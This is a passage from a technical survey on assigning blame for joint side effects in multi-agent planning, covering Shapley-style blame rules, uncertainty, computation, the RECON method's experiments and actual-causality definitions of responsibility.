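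The table gives the total blame under each rule, calculated from this set-up as a multiple of $\Delta$. A coalition can fix either every step or none, so only its weight matters.

| Agents that have to change | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| At least 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
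| At least 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| All 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment showed the same pattern. Marginal contribution assigned too much blame when any one agent could fix the problem, and none when at least two were needed. The Banzhaf index assigned too much in the second row. Average participation never assigned too much, but the total blame it assigned shrank as the need for coordination grew.

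Average participation assigns little blame for a harm that many agents must act together to prevent. If ten agents all had to change together, only one of the 1,023 non-empty coalitions would succeed, and the rule would assign about a thousandth of the blame. This is a serious weakness for joint side effects, because single-agent rules already miss harms that no agent can prevent alone. A planner could scale the shares back up, but they would no longer measure how much of the harm each agent could have prevented.

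### Blame when the policies are uncertain

Whoever assigns the blame must know the agents' policies to do these calculations. But an auditor may have records of only a few runs, which many policies could have produced. Triantafyllou and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a set of plausible policies and test three ways to calculate the Shapley value from that set.

The simplest method uses a single estimate of the policies. In experiments, this typically assigned too much blame, and the excess grew as uncertainty increased. A safer method uses the plausible policies that would have performed best. The real policies cannot have done better than these, so the total blame is never too high, but an individual agent can still receive too much blame.

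The third method satisfies a condition called Blackstone consistency, which requires that uncertainty never raise an agent's blame above what it would be if the policies were known. The name refers to the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The method meets this condition by calculating each agent's blame under every plausible joint policy and taking the lowest value.

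In the corridor, suppose the auditor knows that A and B carried large shelves but has no record of C's.

| C's shelf | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Large | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Unknown, lowest share for each robot | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 6.67 |

The penalty is 10 either way, so choosing the best-performing policy does not help. If the auditor assumes the shelf was large and it was small, C is blamed for 3.33 of a blockage it had no part in. If the auditor makes the opposite mistake, A and B are each blamed for 1.67 too much. Assigning each robot its lowest share avoids both mistakes but leaves a third of the harm unassigned.

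Finding the exact minimum is difficult in larger problems, so Triantafyllou and colleagues use a looser bound. For each coalition, they subtract the best plausible result without the agent from the worst plausible result with it, even if no single policy produces both. In the corridor, this gives A and B 1.67 each and C nothing, so one missing record leaves two thirds of the blame unassigned.

The experiments also show this loss. The Blackstone-consistent Shapley value never assigned an agent too much blame, but the total it assigned fell as uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to the values it would give with known policies, although it assigned less blame overall than the Shapley value. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality dropped to zero even with small errors in the estimates. The robust calculation also took longer. In the graph problem, it took about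 92 seconds, compared with 2 for the ordinary Shapley value.

Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. In the corridor, C would avoid 3.33 of blame if it had a large shelf and its record was missing. An operator that controls its robots' logs could therefore benefit from keeping poor ones.

Another approach is to average over the possibilities. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) defines the expected Shapley value and its variance when the game itself is random. If C's shelf was equally likely to be large or small, the expected shares are 4.17 for A, 4.17 for B and 1.67 for C. This assigns the full 10, and it may be the better choice for planning, where the penalties only have to be right on average. It is harder to defend as a judgment of C's blame, because C is assigned 1.67 even if its shelf was small.

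### Dividing cumulative damage

A robot can contribute to cumulative damage without being able to prevent it. Suppose A crosses a floor three times, B twice and C once, and the coating fails at the fifth crossing, causing damage worth 10. Preventing the damage would require removing at least two of the six crossings. A or B could have done this alone, but C could not. The coalition values are therefore the same as in case one, and the Shapley shares are 5, 5 and 0. Dividing the damage in proportion to the crossings would instead give 5, 3.33 and 1.67.

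| Method | A (3 crossings) | B (2 crossings) | C (1 crossing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with robots as the players | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| In proportion to crossings | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

The proportional split is also the Shapley value of a different game, in which each of the six crossings is a separate player. The crossings all have the same effect, so each gets a sixth of the damage. Adding up the shares for each robot's crossings gives 5, 3.33 and 1.67. Naudot and colleagues warn that grouping players differently changes the game, so the scores from two groupings are not directly comparable. In reinforcement learning, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) also treats each action in a run as a separate player, and estimates its contribution by simulating runs with some actions changed.

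The robot-level shares reflect who could have prevented the damage, and they correctly show that C could not have saved the floor by staying away. But they can change abruptly. If C had crossed twice instead of once, preventing the damage would have meant removing three crossings. A could still do that alone, while B and C would have to act together. The shares would then be 6.67 for A and 1.67 each for B and C. B's share would drop from 5 to 1.67, although B did nothing differently and the damage is the same. The proportional shares would change less, to 4.29, 2.86 and 2.86.

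Proportional shares are a natural way to divide a repair bill, since every crossing wore the floor equally. They also suit robots that plan alone, because a fixed charge of 1.67 per crossing depends only on a robot's own actions. This restores reward independence without a shared counter. However, the charge would apply even on days when the total stayed below the limit, and the robots might take detours that didn't protect the floor.

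The robot-level shares have a different drawback for planning. The most efficient way to save the floor might be for A and C to skip one crossing each, but C's penalty is zero, so it has no reason to skip one.

Neither method singles out the robot that made the fifth crossing. The Shapley value averages over all possible orders, regardless of which one occurred. This is reasonable for wear, but an investigator may need more if the robot that crossed fifth had seen a warning that the floor was about to fail.

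### The cost of checking every coalition

A team of three robots has 8 coalitions, including the empty one. A team of 25 has about 34 million, and a team of 100 has about $10^{30}$. Mu and Najib show that their calculation needs only modest memory because it can process one coalition at a time, but it still has to go through all of them.

Besides handling many coalitions, a program has to work out the best joint policy for everyone in $S$ to find each $\Delta_S$. For the coalition of all the agents, this is the joint planning problem that local penalties are meant to avoid. If a planner can solve it, the robots could just follow the solution. An auditor may still want the blame shares after an event, but a planner needs a counterfactual that takes less computation, such as changing a robot's shelf, which requires one evaluation of the penalty formula per coalition.

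Triantafyllou and colleagues did calculate the best policies, but their larger problem had only four agents and 66 states. They list scaling to more agents and richer environments among the most important tasks for future work.

### Sampling random orders

The standard way to approximate the Shapley value is to draw random orders of the agents, record how much each agent adds to those before it, and average the results. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) bounds the number of orders required. The bound depends on the desired accuracy and on how much one agent can add, but not on the number of coalitions.

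In the corridor, a robot can add between 0 and 10 to the penalty. For a team of 100, the same kind of bound shows that about 1,700 random orders are enough to estimate every robot's share of the blame to within 0.5, with 95 per cent confidence. That takes about 170,000 penalty calculations, which a computer can do easily.

But if 100 robots share a penalty of 10, the average share is only 0.1, so an error of 0.5 makes the estimate useless. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires about 4 million sampled orders. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) points out that existing sampling methods bound the absolute error but not the error relative to the share. It gives a method with a relative bound for one class of games, which arise when users share the cost of a network. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) gives one for a class of fair-division problems.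 A general method is unlikely, because even a constant-factor approximation is intractable for threshold games unless P = NP, according to a proof cited in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025).

Choosing the samples more carefully can help. *Shapley Values* (2025) studies paired sampling, which can match each random order with its reverse. In case one, any such pair gives the exact answer, because A comes before B in one order and after it in the other. Pairing does not help in case two, because the robot in the middle of an order is also in the middle of its reverse.

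Estimating how agents in a group interact is harder than estimating each agent's share of the blame. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) bounds the variance of both kinds of estimate for a fixed number of sampled coalitions. Under one sampling scheme, the bound grows with the logarithm of team size for a single agent, but in proportion to team size for a pair. An auditor who wants to know which two robots tend to block each other therefore needs many more samples in a large team.

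Sometimes a single-agent test is good enough. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers teams of AI agents whose skills overlap. A single marginal contribution is a reliable substitute for an agent's Shapley value if the agent's contribution hardly depends on who else is present, but not if two agents do the same job, such as checking the same work. The argument assumes diminishing returns, under which an agent's Shapley value lies between what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last. Case two breaks this assumption, because a robot adds nothing when it changes first or last, yet its Shapley value is 3.33.

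### Penalties with a simple structure

Exact calculation is feasible for some large teams if the penalty has a suitable form. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) does this for product games in time that grows with the square of the team size.

Kakimura and Terai study weighted majority games, which were designed for voting. Each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The floor has the same structure, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a quota of 5. Their method counts coalitions by multiplying polynomials. To find B's share, for example, it represents the other two robots by

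$$(1 + x^3)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x^3 + x^4.$$

Each exponent is the number of crossings in one of the four coalitions that A and C can form. B's two crossings are decisive if the others have made three or four, as in two of the four coalitions. B's Banzhaf index is therefore half of 10, or 5. For C, the polynomial is $(1+x^3)(1+x^2) = 1 + x^2 + x^3 + x^5$. C's single crossing is decisive only if the others have made exactly four, and there is no $x^4$ term, so C's index is 0.

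The Shapley calculation also tracks the number of robots in each coalition. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots times the limit. For 50 robots and a limit of 100 crossings, this is about 5,000 steps times a small factor, whereas there are about $10^{15}$ coalitions. The method is slow only when the limit is very large.

Grouping the robots also reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. If 100 warehouse robots are grouped into 10 fleets, there are 1,024 coalitions of fleets. Naudot and colleagues describe the Owen value, which applies the Shapley calculation between groups and then within them, so each robot still gets its own share of the blame.

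The logarithmic penalty that Rustagi and Saisubramanian used is simpler still if the counterfactual is to remove a robot. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so each term of their formula can be divided separately. Robots with the same feature value have the same effect on its term and pay equal shares of it:

$$\beta_i = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{values of } i} \frac{\beta_k \log(\alpha_d N_k + 1)}{N_k}.$$

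Suppose two robots out of 25 block the corridor with large shelves, and only large shelves in the corridor count toward the penalty. With the earlier parameters, the penalty is 11.0. Each of the two robots gets 5.5 of the blame and the other 23 get none. The program doesn't have to check any coalitions to work this out.

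## Replanning with individual penalties

Assigning blame reduces harm only if a robot uses its share to plan again and chooses differently. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, the robots first plan only for their tasks, producing naive policies. The monitor then scores those policies together. If the joint penalty exceeds the tolerance, RECON splits it among the robots, and they plan again with the task as the first priority and the local penalty as the second.

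The last step uses lexicographic value iteration. Ordinary value iteration estimates how good each state is, then repeatedly updates each estimate using the estimates for the states that can come next, until the values settle. The lexicographic version first does this for the task and removes the actions that lose more than the slack allows. It then runs value iteration for the penalty, using only the remaining actions.

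In case one, RECON's penalties for the corridor are 4 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. If each robot has a detour within its slack, all three take their detours and the corridor is left empty, although a detour by A or B alone would have been enough.

The monitor could then score the new policies and split the penalty again. Rustagi and Saisubramanian run the steps only once because repeating them takes a lot of computation. The robots therefore compute their new policies using penalties that RECON calculated from their old policies.

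### Penalties for a plan the robots have dropped

Suppose A and B block the north corridor under their naive policies, while an equally long south corridor is empty. RECON gives each robot a local penalty of 5 in the north and 0 in the south. Both robots replan and go south, so the joint penalty is still 10.

The zero penalty for the south corridor was correct only while no robot went there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general difficulty that each agent faces a different learning problem whenever other agents update their policies. In that account, the agent's own transitions change. Transition independence prevents this for the warehouse robots, but their expected penalties still change.

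Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge that the local penalties don't reflect the harm a different joint policy would cause, so side effects may persist after replanning. They address this by training a model to predict a robot's penalty from a few features. In the warehouse, these are the size of the robot's shelf, the stage of its delivery and whether it is in a corridor. The features leave out the robot's coordinates, so what the model learns in the north corridor also applies in the south. It would predict a penalty of about 5 for a large shelf in either corridor, so A and B would both look for a third route.

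This works well if there is a harmless third route. If every route goes through a corridor, the predicted penalties tie, and A and B may still meet in the south. The model also penalises a robot for taking a large shelf through an empty corridor, because its features don't include the other robots' positions. In effect, it learns to keep large shelves out of corridors, which prevents blockages but can leave the corridors unused.

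One version of the model also trains on RECON's counterfactual neighbours. This could help if, for example, every robot that entered a corridor under the naive policies had a large shelf. The data would not separate the effect of the shelf from that of the corridor, so the model might penalise a robot for driving through with no load. A counterfactual in which A has no shelf and the penalty drops to 0 provides the missing comparison.

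The contrast is weaker in case two. If A has no shelf, B and C still block the corridor, and RECON's formula gives A a share of 2. A model trained on both examples would predict 3.33 for a large shelf and 2 for no shelf, so a robot without a shelf would still have an incentive to stay away.

### Tests in three simulated domains

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three domains and averaged the results over five instances of each.

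- **Underwater sampling.** Robots collect two types of sample near coral on a 20-by-20 grid, and the instances differ in where the coral is.
- **Kitchen.** On a 15-by-15 grid, 80 per cent of the robots cook tomato and onion soup and the rest clean. The harm comes from taking anything used for the soup near a garbage bin. One cook could do that alone, so this is not clearly a joint side effect.
- **Warehouse.** Each robot fetches its assigned shelf, takes it to a counter and brings it back. The instances differ in where the narrow corridors are.

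Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested how many robots have to replan by letting between 10 and 100 per cent of the robots in teams of 25 do so, starting with those that had the most blame. They report that RECON reduced the harm without changing many robots' policies. When they compared RECON with other methods, they let half of each team replan. RECON and both of its generalised versions had the lowest penalties in all three domains, across a range of team sizes.

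Letting only some robots replan can prevent unnecessary detours. In case one, if A replans and B does not, A goes round and B goes through. But a robot with a lot of blame may be unable to reduce it by replanning, because RECON's counterfactuals change a robot's shelf, while replanning changes its route. If only B has another route within its slack, A and B still have equal blame, but choosing A to replan achieves nothing.

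Ties make the ranking arbitrary. When D carries a small shelf and the other three robots carry large ones, all four have a blame of 2.5. If two of the four replan, half of the possible pairs include D, and replanning any of those pairs leaves two large shelves in the corridor.

The run times below are for 100 robots, in minutes.

| Domain | Considerate reward | Difference reward | RECON | Generalised RECON | Generalised, with counterfactual data |
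|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater sampling | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Kitchen | 121.3 | 174.4 | 205.1 | 254.4 | 288 |
| Warehouse | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 16.1 | 19.0 |

Run times grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, which supports the claim that the method scales. Generalising with counterfactual data took 40 to 53 per cent longer than plain RECON. The run time for the kitchen was almost five hours, which is acceptable if the robots plan once for a fixed layout, but not if the orders change during the day.

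### How fair the comparison was

The authors modified both of the methods they compared with RECON. Their version of the difference reward charges robot $i$

$$B_i(s) = R_N(s) - \max_{s'} R_N(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the valid counterfactual neighbours. RECON subtracts the minimum here, so it compares the robot with its least harmful alternative. The modified difference reward compares it with its most harmful one.

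The modified rule can reverse the sign of the charge. Suppose two underwater robots near a coral both carry samples of type A, and either could have carried type B or nothing. Under the paper's logarithmic formula, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ for both types, the penalty is $10\ln 3$, or 11.0. If one robot switched to type B, the penalty would be $10\ln 2 + 10\ln 2$, or 13.9, and if that robot carried nothing, it would be 6.9. The modified rule charges each robot $11.0 - 13.9 = -2.9$, which rewards it for being near the coral. A standard difference reward that removed the robot would charge it $11.0 - 6.9 = 4.1$.

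The considerate method gives each robot a weighted sum of its task reward and the other robots' share of the penalty, $R_N(s) - B_i(s)$. This differs substantially from Alamdari and colleagues' single considerate learner, and it leaves out the robot's own share. If blame is split equally, each robot accounts for only half the harm in a team of two, compared with 96 per cent in a team of 25.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also designed the penalty that RECON minimises and used the same penalty to score the results. The experiments are good evidence that RECON lowers this penalty, but weaker evidence that it beats difference rewards in general.

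### A trial with two robots

The only physical test used two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, on an indoor map. The table gives the percentage of states with side effects.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive policy | 40.33% | 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% | 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% | 4.77 |
| Generalised RECON, with counterfactual data | 10.33% | 5.33 |

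Generalised RECON cut the side effects by about three quarters. The layout made some of them unavoidable, so the remaining 10.33 per cent may be close to the best possible result. The difference reward did hardly better than no mitigation, and the considerate reward did worse. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the considerate reward's result to the small team, in which each robot was less cautious because it received a smaller part of the penalty.

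A single robot could cause the harm in this trial. According to Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page, the penalty applied when either or both robots carried boxes over marked locations. A robot could therefore avoid the harm by treating those locations as bad whatever the other robot did, which a fixed local penalty can express exactly. The trial shows that learned local penalties can steer real robots away from harmful places, but it is a weak test of dividing blame for a joint harm.

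### When the blamed robots all replan at once

If there are two equal corridors and no third route, robots that replan at the same time can keep switching between them, and repeating RECON's steps would not end this cycle.

Randomness can break it. If both robots replan with probability one half in each round, there is a one-half chance per round that exactly one of them moves, which separates them. They therefore need two rounds on average. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) mention an older algorithm, DSA, that randomises updates in this way.

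The robots can also take turns replanning. Under a difference reward, when only one robot changes its policy, its individual penalty and the joint penalty change by the same amount. This property makes the situation a potential game, with the joint penalty as its potential.

Suppose the robots replan one at a time, and each switches policies only if that lowers its charge. Every switch then lowers the joint penalty. The robots have a finite number of fixed policies to choose from, so the joint penalty cannot keep falling. The process must therefore stop, at a joint plan where no robot can lower its charge by switching alone.

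The argument holds only if the monitor recalculates the charges after every switch and each robot's set of permitted policies stays the same. Lexicographic planning keeps this set fixed because the slack depends only on the robot's own task values, which other robots cannot change under transition and reward independence.

That plan may still be bad, as in case two, where every difference reward is zero. The next table compares both ways of updating, assuming that every robot has a detour within its slack and takes it only if that lowers its penalty. When the robots update in turn, the monitor recalculates all the penalties after each change.

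| Rule and timing | Case one: detours | Case one: harm left | Case two: detours | Case two: harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward, all at once | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Difference reward, in turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| RECON, all at once | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| RECON, in turn | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fewest detours that clear the corridor | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

RECON gives the best result in both cases. In case two, A's share of the blame is 3.33 in the corridor and 2 outside it, so A leaves even though leaving does not reduce the harm. B's share is then 4 in the corridor and 0 outside it, so B leaves too, and C has no reason to leave. RECON spreads blame over all the robots, which gets them out of a situation where a difference reward leaves them stuck.

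However, RECON does not make the problem a potential game, so taking turns can also increase the harm. Suppose the north corridor has a penalty of 10 once it contains five large shelves, and the south corridor has a penalty of 9 once it contains two. B, C, D and E each have a large shelf in the north corridor, and F has one in the south. A also has a large shelf and must join one of the two groups.

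| A's choice | Joint penalty | A's share under RECON |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 1.82 |
| South | 9 | 2.19 |

A goes north because more robots share the blame there, even though the joint penalty is higher. A difference reward would penalize A by the full 10 for going north or 9 for going south, so A would go south.

### Checking the changes before making them

Taking turns is slow, because 100 robots need 100 separate rounds of planning. Ilin and Richtárik let all the agents search for improvements at the same time and add a coordinator that decides which changes to accept. Their teams consist of language-model agents, each of which controls several robots. The gain from a proposal $u$ by agent $b$ is the fall in the overall loss $F$ if everyone else's part of the plan $x$ stays the same:

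$$F(x) - F(x_{-b}, u).$$

Two proposals can each have a positive gain and still do damage when both are accepted. One safe rule is to accept proposals together only if the agents involved share no term of $F$, since their gains then add up. If 100 robots work in 10 separate areas with 10 robots in each, one robot per area can change at the same time, so giving every robot a turn takes 10 rounds instead of 100. If any robot can meet any other, this rule allows only one change at a time.

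The coordinator can also test combinations of proposals and accept the best. In case one, A and B would both propose a detour. Either detour alone removes the penalty of 10, and a second would only add delay, so the coordinator would accept only one. In the experiments, testing combinations cut the search time by about 30 per cent compared with accepting only proposals that could not interfere.

Each agent's prompt also listed the collisions found so far with other agents' robots. This list serves the same purpose as a local penalty, but the program recalculates the collisions from the other robots' current routes. Three-agent teams found collision-free plans in every run with the list and rarely without it.

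This method also fails in case two. Ilin and Richtárik's guarantee excludes traps that agents can leave only by changing together, such as two software modules with a shared interface. A coordinator could escape such a trap by asking pairs of robots for joint proposals, but it would then be doing some of the joint planning that local penalties are supposed to replace.

Zheng and colleagues describe two learning algorithms, MACPO and IsCPO, that also update the agents' policies one at a time during training. IsCPO uses a random order and passes information along so that later updates account for how earlier ones affect the shared constraint. Neither algorithm divides the blame for a violation among the agents.

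### When no slack is left

In some of Rustagi and Saisubramanian's tests, harm remained even after every robot had replanned. They explain that the robots must complete their tasks optimally, and that it may be impossible to do this without side effects. This implies a slack of zero, although they do not state a value. (The tolerance of zero in their experiments is a different setting.)

With zero slack, a robot can avoid harm only by choosing among equally good plans. Grid worlds have many such plans. A robot that must go five squares across and five up has 252 shortest routes if nothing is in the way. In a real building, one route is usually at least slightly shorter than the others, and a robot with zero slack must take it. If the corridor is 20 metres long and the side aisle is 20.1, no penalty for the corridor will change the robot's route. Results from grids may therefore overstate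 how much harm robots can avoid without giving up any task performance.

Allowing some slack creates a different problem if the robot's best option is to wait. Suppose A is ten steps from its goal, each step costs 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$. The remaining trip costs

$$\frac{1-0.95^{10}}{0.05} \approx 8.0.$$

Letting B go first delays A by one step, which adds $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.6, to A's cost. The planner allows this only if $\eta = 0.05\,\delta$ is at least 0.6, so the slack $\delta$ must be at least about 12, which is more than the cost of the whole trip.

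A's local state does not include the time, so if A may wait once, it may wait at every step. The corridor has a penalty and waiting has none, so A waits forever if there is no other route. Waiting forever has a total cost of 20, which is 12 more than the trip. That equals A's slack, so the plan is allowed even though A never delivers the shelf.

Rustagi (2025), in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describes a check for a related fault. When a robot's priorities depend on its situation, combining the policies for different situations can make it get stuck in a loop. The program tests whether the robot can reach its goal from every state and, if it can't, revises the lowest-priority policies first. A similar test would detect the robot that never stops waiting.

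### Searching over who gives way

Comparing plans in which different robots give way can also avoid unnecessary detours. Conflict-based search, a standard method for planning paths for several agents, first plans each path separately. When two paths collide, it creates two versions of the problem, each barring a different one of the two agents from the place of the collision at that time. In each version, it replans only the barred agent's path. It then continues with the version whose paths take the least time in total.

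Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences*, combine this search with an order of priority among objectives. They report that their algorithm finds optimal solutions with up to ten objectives and succeeds more often than existing methods on standard benchmarks. The paper deals with collisions between agents' paths and does not divide blame among the agents.

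The same branching could clear the corridor. In case one, the search would try barring A and barring B, and keep whichever detour was shorter. In case two, barring one robot would not be enough, so the search would branch again and bar a second. It could continue where robots with difference rewards get stuck, because a single step does not have to reduce the harm. However, Parimi and Williams (2026) point out in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* that conflict-based search gives high-quality solutions but scales poorly.

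Parimi and Williams add a shared risk budget. Each agent gets part of the budget and looks for the shortest path whose risk stays within that part. If an agent finds no path, the planner divides the budget again. Suppose three robots have 3 units each, and their safest paths need 5, 1 and 2. The first robot is 2 units short and the others have 3 to spare between them, so the planner can change the split to 5, 1 and 3.

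In another version, the planner sets a weight $p$ on risk. Each agent minimises its path length plus $p$ times its risk, and the planner raises $p$ when the total risk is over budget and lowers it when the total is under. With $p = 2$, a detour that removes 2 units of risk is worth taking only if it adds less than 4 to the path length, so a robot whose detour adds 1 would take it and a robot whose detour adds 8 would not. Blame ranking does not account for the length of the detour, since it measures only how much each robot contributed to the harm.

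In their examples, the agents took wide detours when the budget was zero and cut through the risky area when it was larger. But the model adds up the risks of the separate paths to get the total risk, so it can't represent two large shelves that cause harm only when they are together, unless another rule first turns their joint penalty into individual risks.

### Tasks that depend on each other

RECON assumes that the robots' tasks are independent. This assumption is hard to drop because, if the tasks depended on each other, changing one robot's behaviour would change what the others can do. RECON can recalculate the penalty with a different shelf while every robot stays where it is. But if three robots carry one load, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a different push from one of them moves the load and the other two robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian plan to study tightly coupled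 tasks, in which agents depend on each other to do the work. Rustagi's later plans also include agents that hinder each other's tasks.

Merging traffic has a similar dependence, since a driver who brakes affects the cars behind. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trains automated cars to join a motorway among human drivers. For each car, it estimates the risk of the worst outcomes and holds the car responsible only for the risk beyond that of a safe reference policy.

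Teng and colleagues argue that attribution alone does not ensure that agents can make their corrections together. For example, two cars may each be able to avoid a collision by moving into the same gap. CARGO therefore assigns each car a reduction in risk that matches what that car can achieve in one update. It checks these reductions together against every car's safety limit and scales them if necessary. RECON has no such step between splitting the penalty and replanning.

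In simulated heavy traffic, CARGO's success rate was 66.04 per cent higher than the best competing method's, and its crash rate was 56.23 per cent lower than the lowest competing rate. These figures are for the whole system, which also learns how the cars influence each other and rewards them for cooperating, so they do not isolate the joint check's contribution.

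## Tracing responsibility for a harm that has happened

An investigator usually starts with the log of a single incident. The blame rules so far mostly compare policies by their average results, which can mislead about a single event. Suppose A could have avoided the corridor by taking the side aisle, which is clear on 49 days out of 50. A rule based on expected penalties would blame A for not taking the aisle, because on average it is a good alternative. But if a fallen pallet had blocked the aisle that day, the detour would have failed.

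In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic ask which actions caused a particular outcome and how responsible each agent was for it. Their model extends the Dec-MDP to agents whose combined observations may not reveal the whole state. Each agent bases its decisions on its own information state.

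### Running the same day again

A Dec-MDP gives the probability of each next state after any action. That is enough for planning, but it doesn't tell an investigator what would have happened on the day in question. A structural causal model adds the missing part by separating fixed rules from chance:

$$S_t = g(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U_t), \qquad A_{i,t} = h_i(I_{i,t}, V_{i,t}).$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $A_{t-1}$ is the previous joint action, and $I_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s information state. The functions $g$ and $h_i$ are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise terms $U_t$ and $V_{i,t}$. The context is a complete list of their values. A model and a context together determine exactly one run.

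A counterfactual run takes three steps:

1. Work out the context behind the recorded run.
2. Replace the action in question with an alternative.
3. Run the model forward with the same context, letting every later state and decision follow from the change.

The fallen pallet is part of the context, so it falls in the new run too. Later actions can change because the agents still follow their policies and may now face different situations. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic assume that the investigator knows both the model and the context. This is a strong assumption, and much of the later work is an attempt to weaken it.

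### But-for causes and degrees of responsibility

The oldest test, which is also basic to the law, is whether the harm would have happened but for the action. A set of actions is a but-for cause if it meets three conditions:

- The actions and the harm both happened.
- Some alternative to those actions would have prevented the harm in the same context.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

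In case one, A's choice of a large shelf is a but-for cause of the blockage, and so is B's. In case two, no single choice is a but-for cause, but each of the three pairs of choices is. If D joins them with a small shelf, D's choice is not part of any but-for cause, because any set of changed choices that clears the corridor would still clear it if D's choice stayed the same.

Halpern and Pearl developed a broader definition. Halpern's 2015 modification, discussed here, lets the investigator hold some other actions, called the contingency, at their recorded values during the new run. Holding them fixed stops other agents from responding to the change in ways that hide its effect, and using recorded values limits the test to what actually happened. In the corridor, this definition gives the same causes as the narrower one because the robots don't react to each other's shelves.

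Chockler and Halpern used causes to define a degree of responsibility. For each cause that includes at least one of an agent's actions, let $m$ be the number of that agent's actions in the cause, and let $k$ be the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest value of $m/k$ across these causes, or 0 if none of its actions belongs to any cause.

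In case one, A and B each score $1/1 = 1$, and C scores 0. In case two, each robot belongs to a pair, so each scores 1/2. The scores measure how close each robot came to being decisive. They are not shares of a fixed amount, since they add up to 2 in case one and 1.5 in case two. If ten robots with large shelves block the corridor, nine of them would have to change to clear it, so each robot scores 1/9.

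### When an early change alters later decisions

These definitions work well when everybody acts once. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic show what can go wrong over several steps, using two poisonings.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

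Removing only the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would find clean water and poison it at the second chance. The investigator has to change both actions to save the victim, so the but-for cause is "poisoned the water the first time and did not poison it the second time". Oddly, this cause includes the assassin's restraint, which belongs there only because the assassin would have poisoned the water the second time if it had still been clean.

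Holding the second action at its recorded value solves this problem, so the Halpern-Pearl definition correctly picks out the first poisoning. But the same method fails in the other example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine. The assassin sees which drink has the antidote and poisons the other. In the recorded case, the antidote goes into the water and the poison into the wine, and the victim dies.

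The assassin's choice is a cause under both definitions, because the antidote would have neutralised poison in the water. The bodyguard's choice is also a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, because the victim survives if the investigator keeps the poison in the wine and moves the antidote there. But if the bodyguard had actually put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

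A known repair for the Halpern-Pearl definition is to exclude abnormal new runs. Here, that would exclude any run in which the assassin puts the poison in the same drink as the antidote. But the victim survives only in those runs, so under the repaired definition no action counts as a cause of the death, including the assassin's.

### A definition based on what each agent knew when it acted

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose two conditions for identifying causes. Counterfactual eligibility allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state in the counterfactual run as in the recorded one. Actual cause-witness minimality requires that no smaller combination of cause and contingency be enough to change the outcome.

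The definition starts from a but-for cause and the alternative actions that would have prevented the harm. It then sorts the changed actions by the agent's information state when it acts. An action belongs to the cause if that state is the same in the actual and alternative runs, and to the contingency if it differs.

In the repeated poisoning example, the assassin has the same information in both runs at the first chance to poison the water, so the first poisoning is the cause. At the second chance, the water is poisoned in one run and clean in the other, so the second action is part of the contingency. In the bodyguard example, changing the assassin's choice alone saves the victim. Any set of choices that also includes the bodyguard's is larger than necessary, so only the assassin caused the death.

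The contingency here can set an action to something the agent did not do, whereas Halpern's can only hold actions at their recorded values. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic argue that a cause must have happened in its actual circumstances, but that a contingency need not have.

### Planning a second attempt should not lower the score

Even when the cause is identified correctly, the Chockler-Halpern score can assign less responsibility to a more determined assassin for the same death. An assassin who would poison the water only once scores 1, while one who would also use the second chance scores 1/2, because $k$ includes the extra action in the contingency.

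The revised score leaves an agent's own contingency actions out of the count:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_c b_c\, m_c/k_c}{\sum_c b_c}, \qquad k_c = |\text{cause}_c| + |\text{contingency}_c| - w_c.$$

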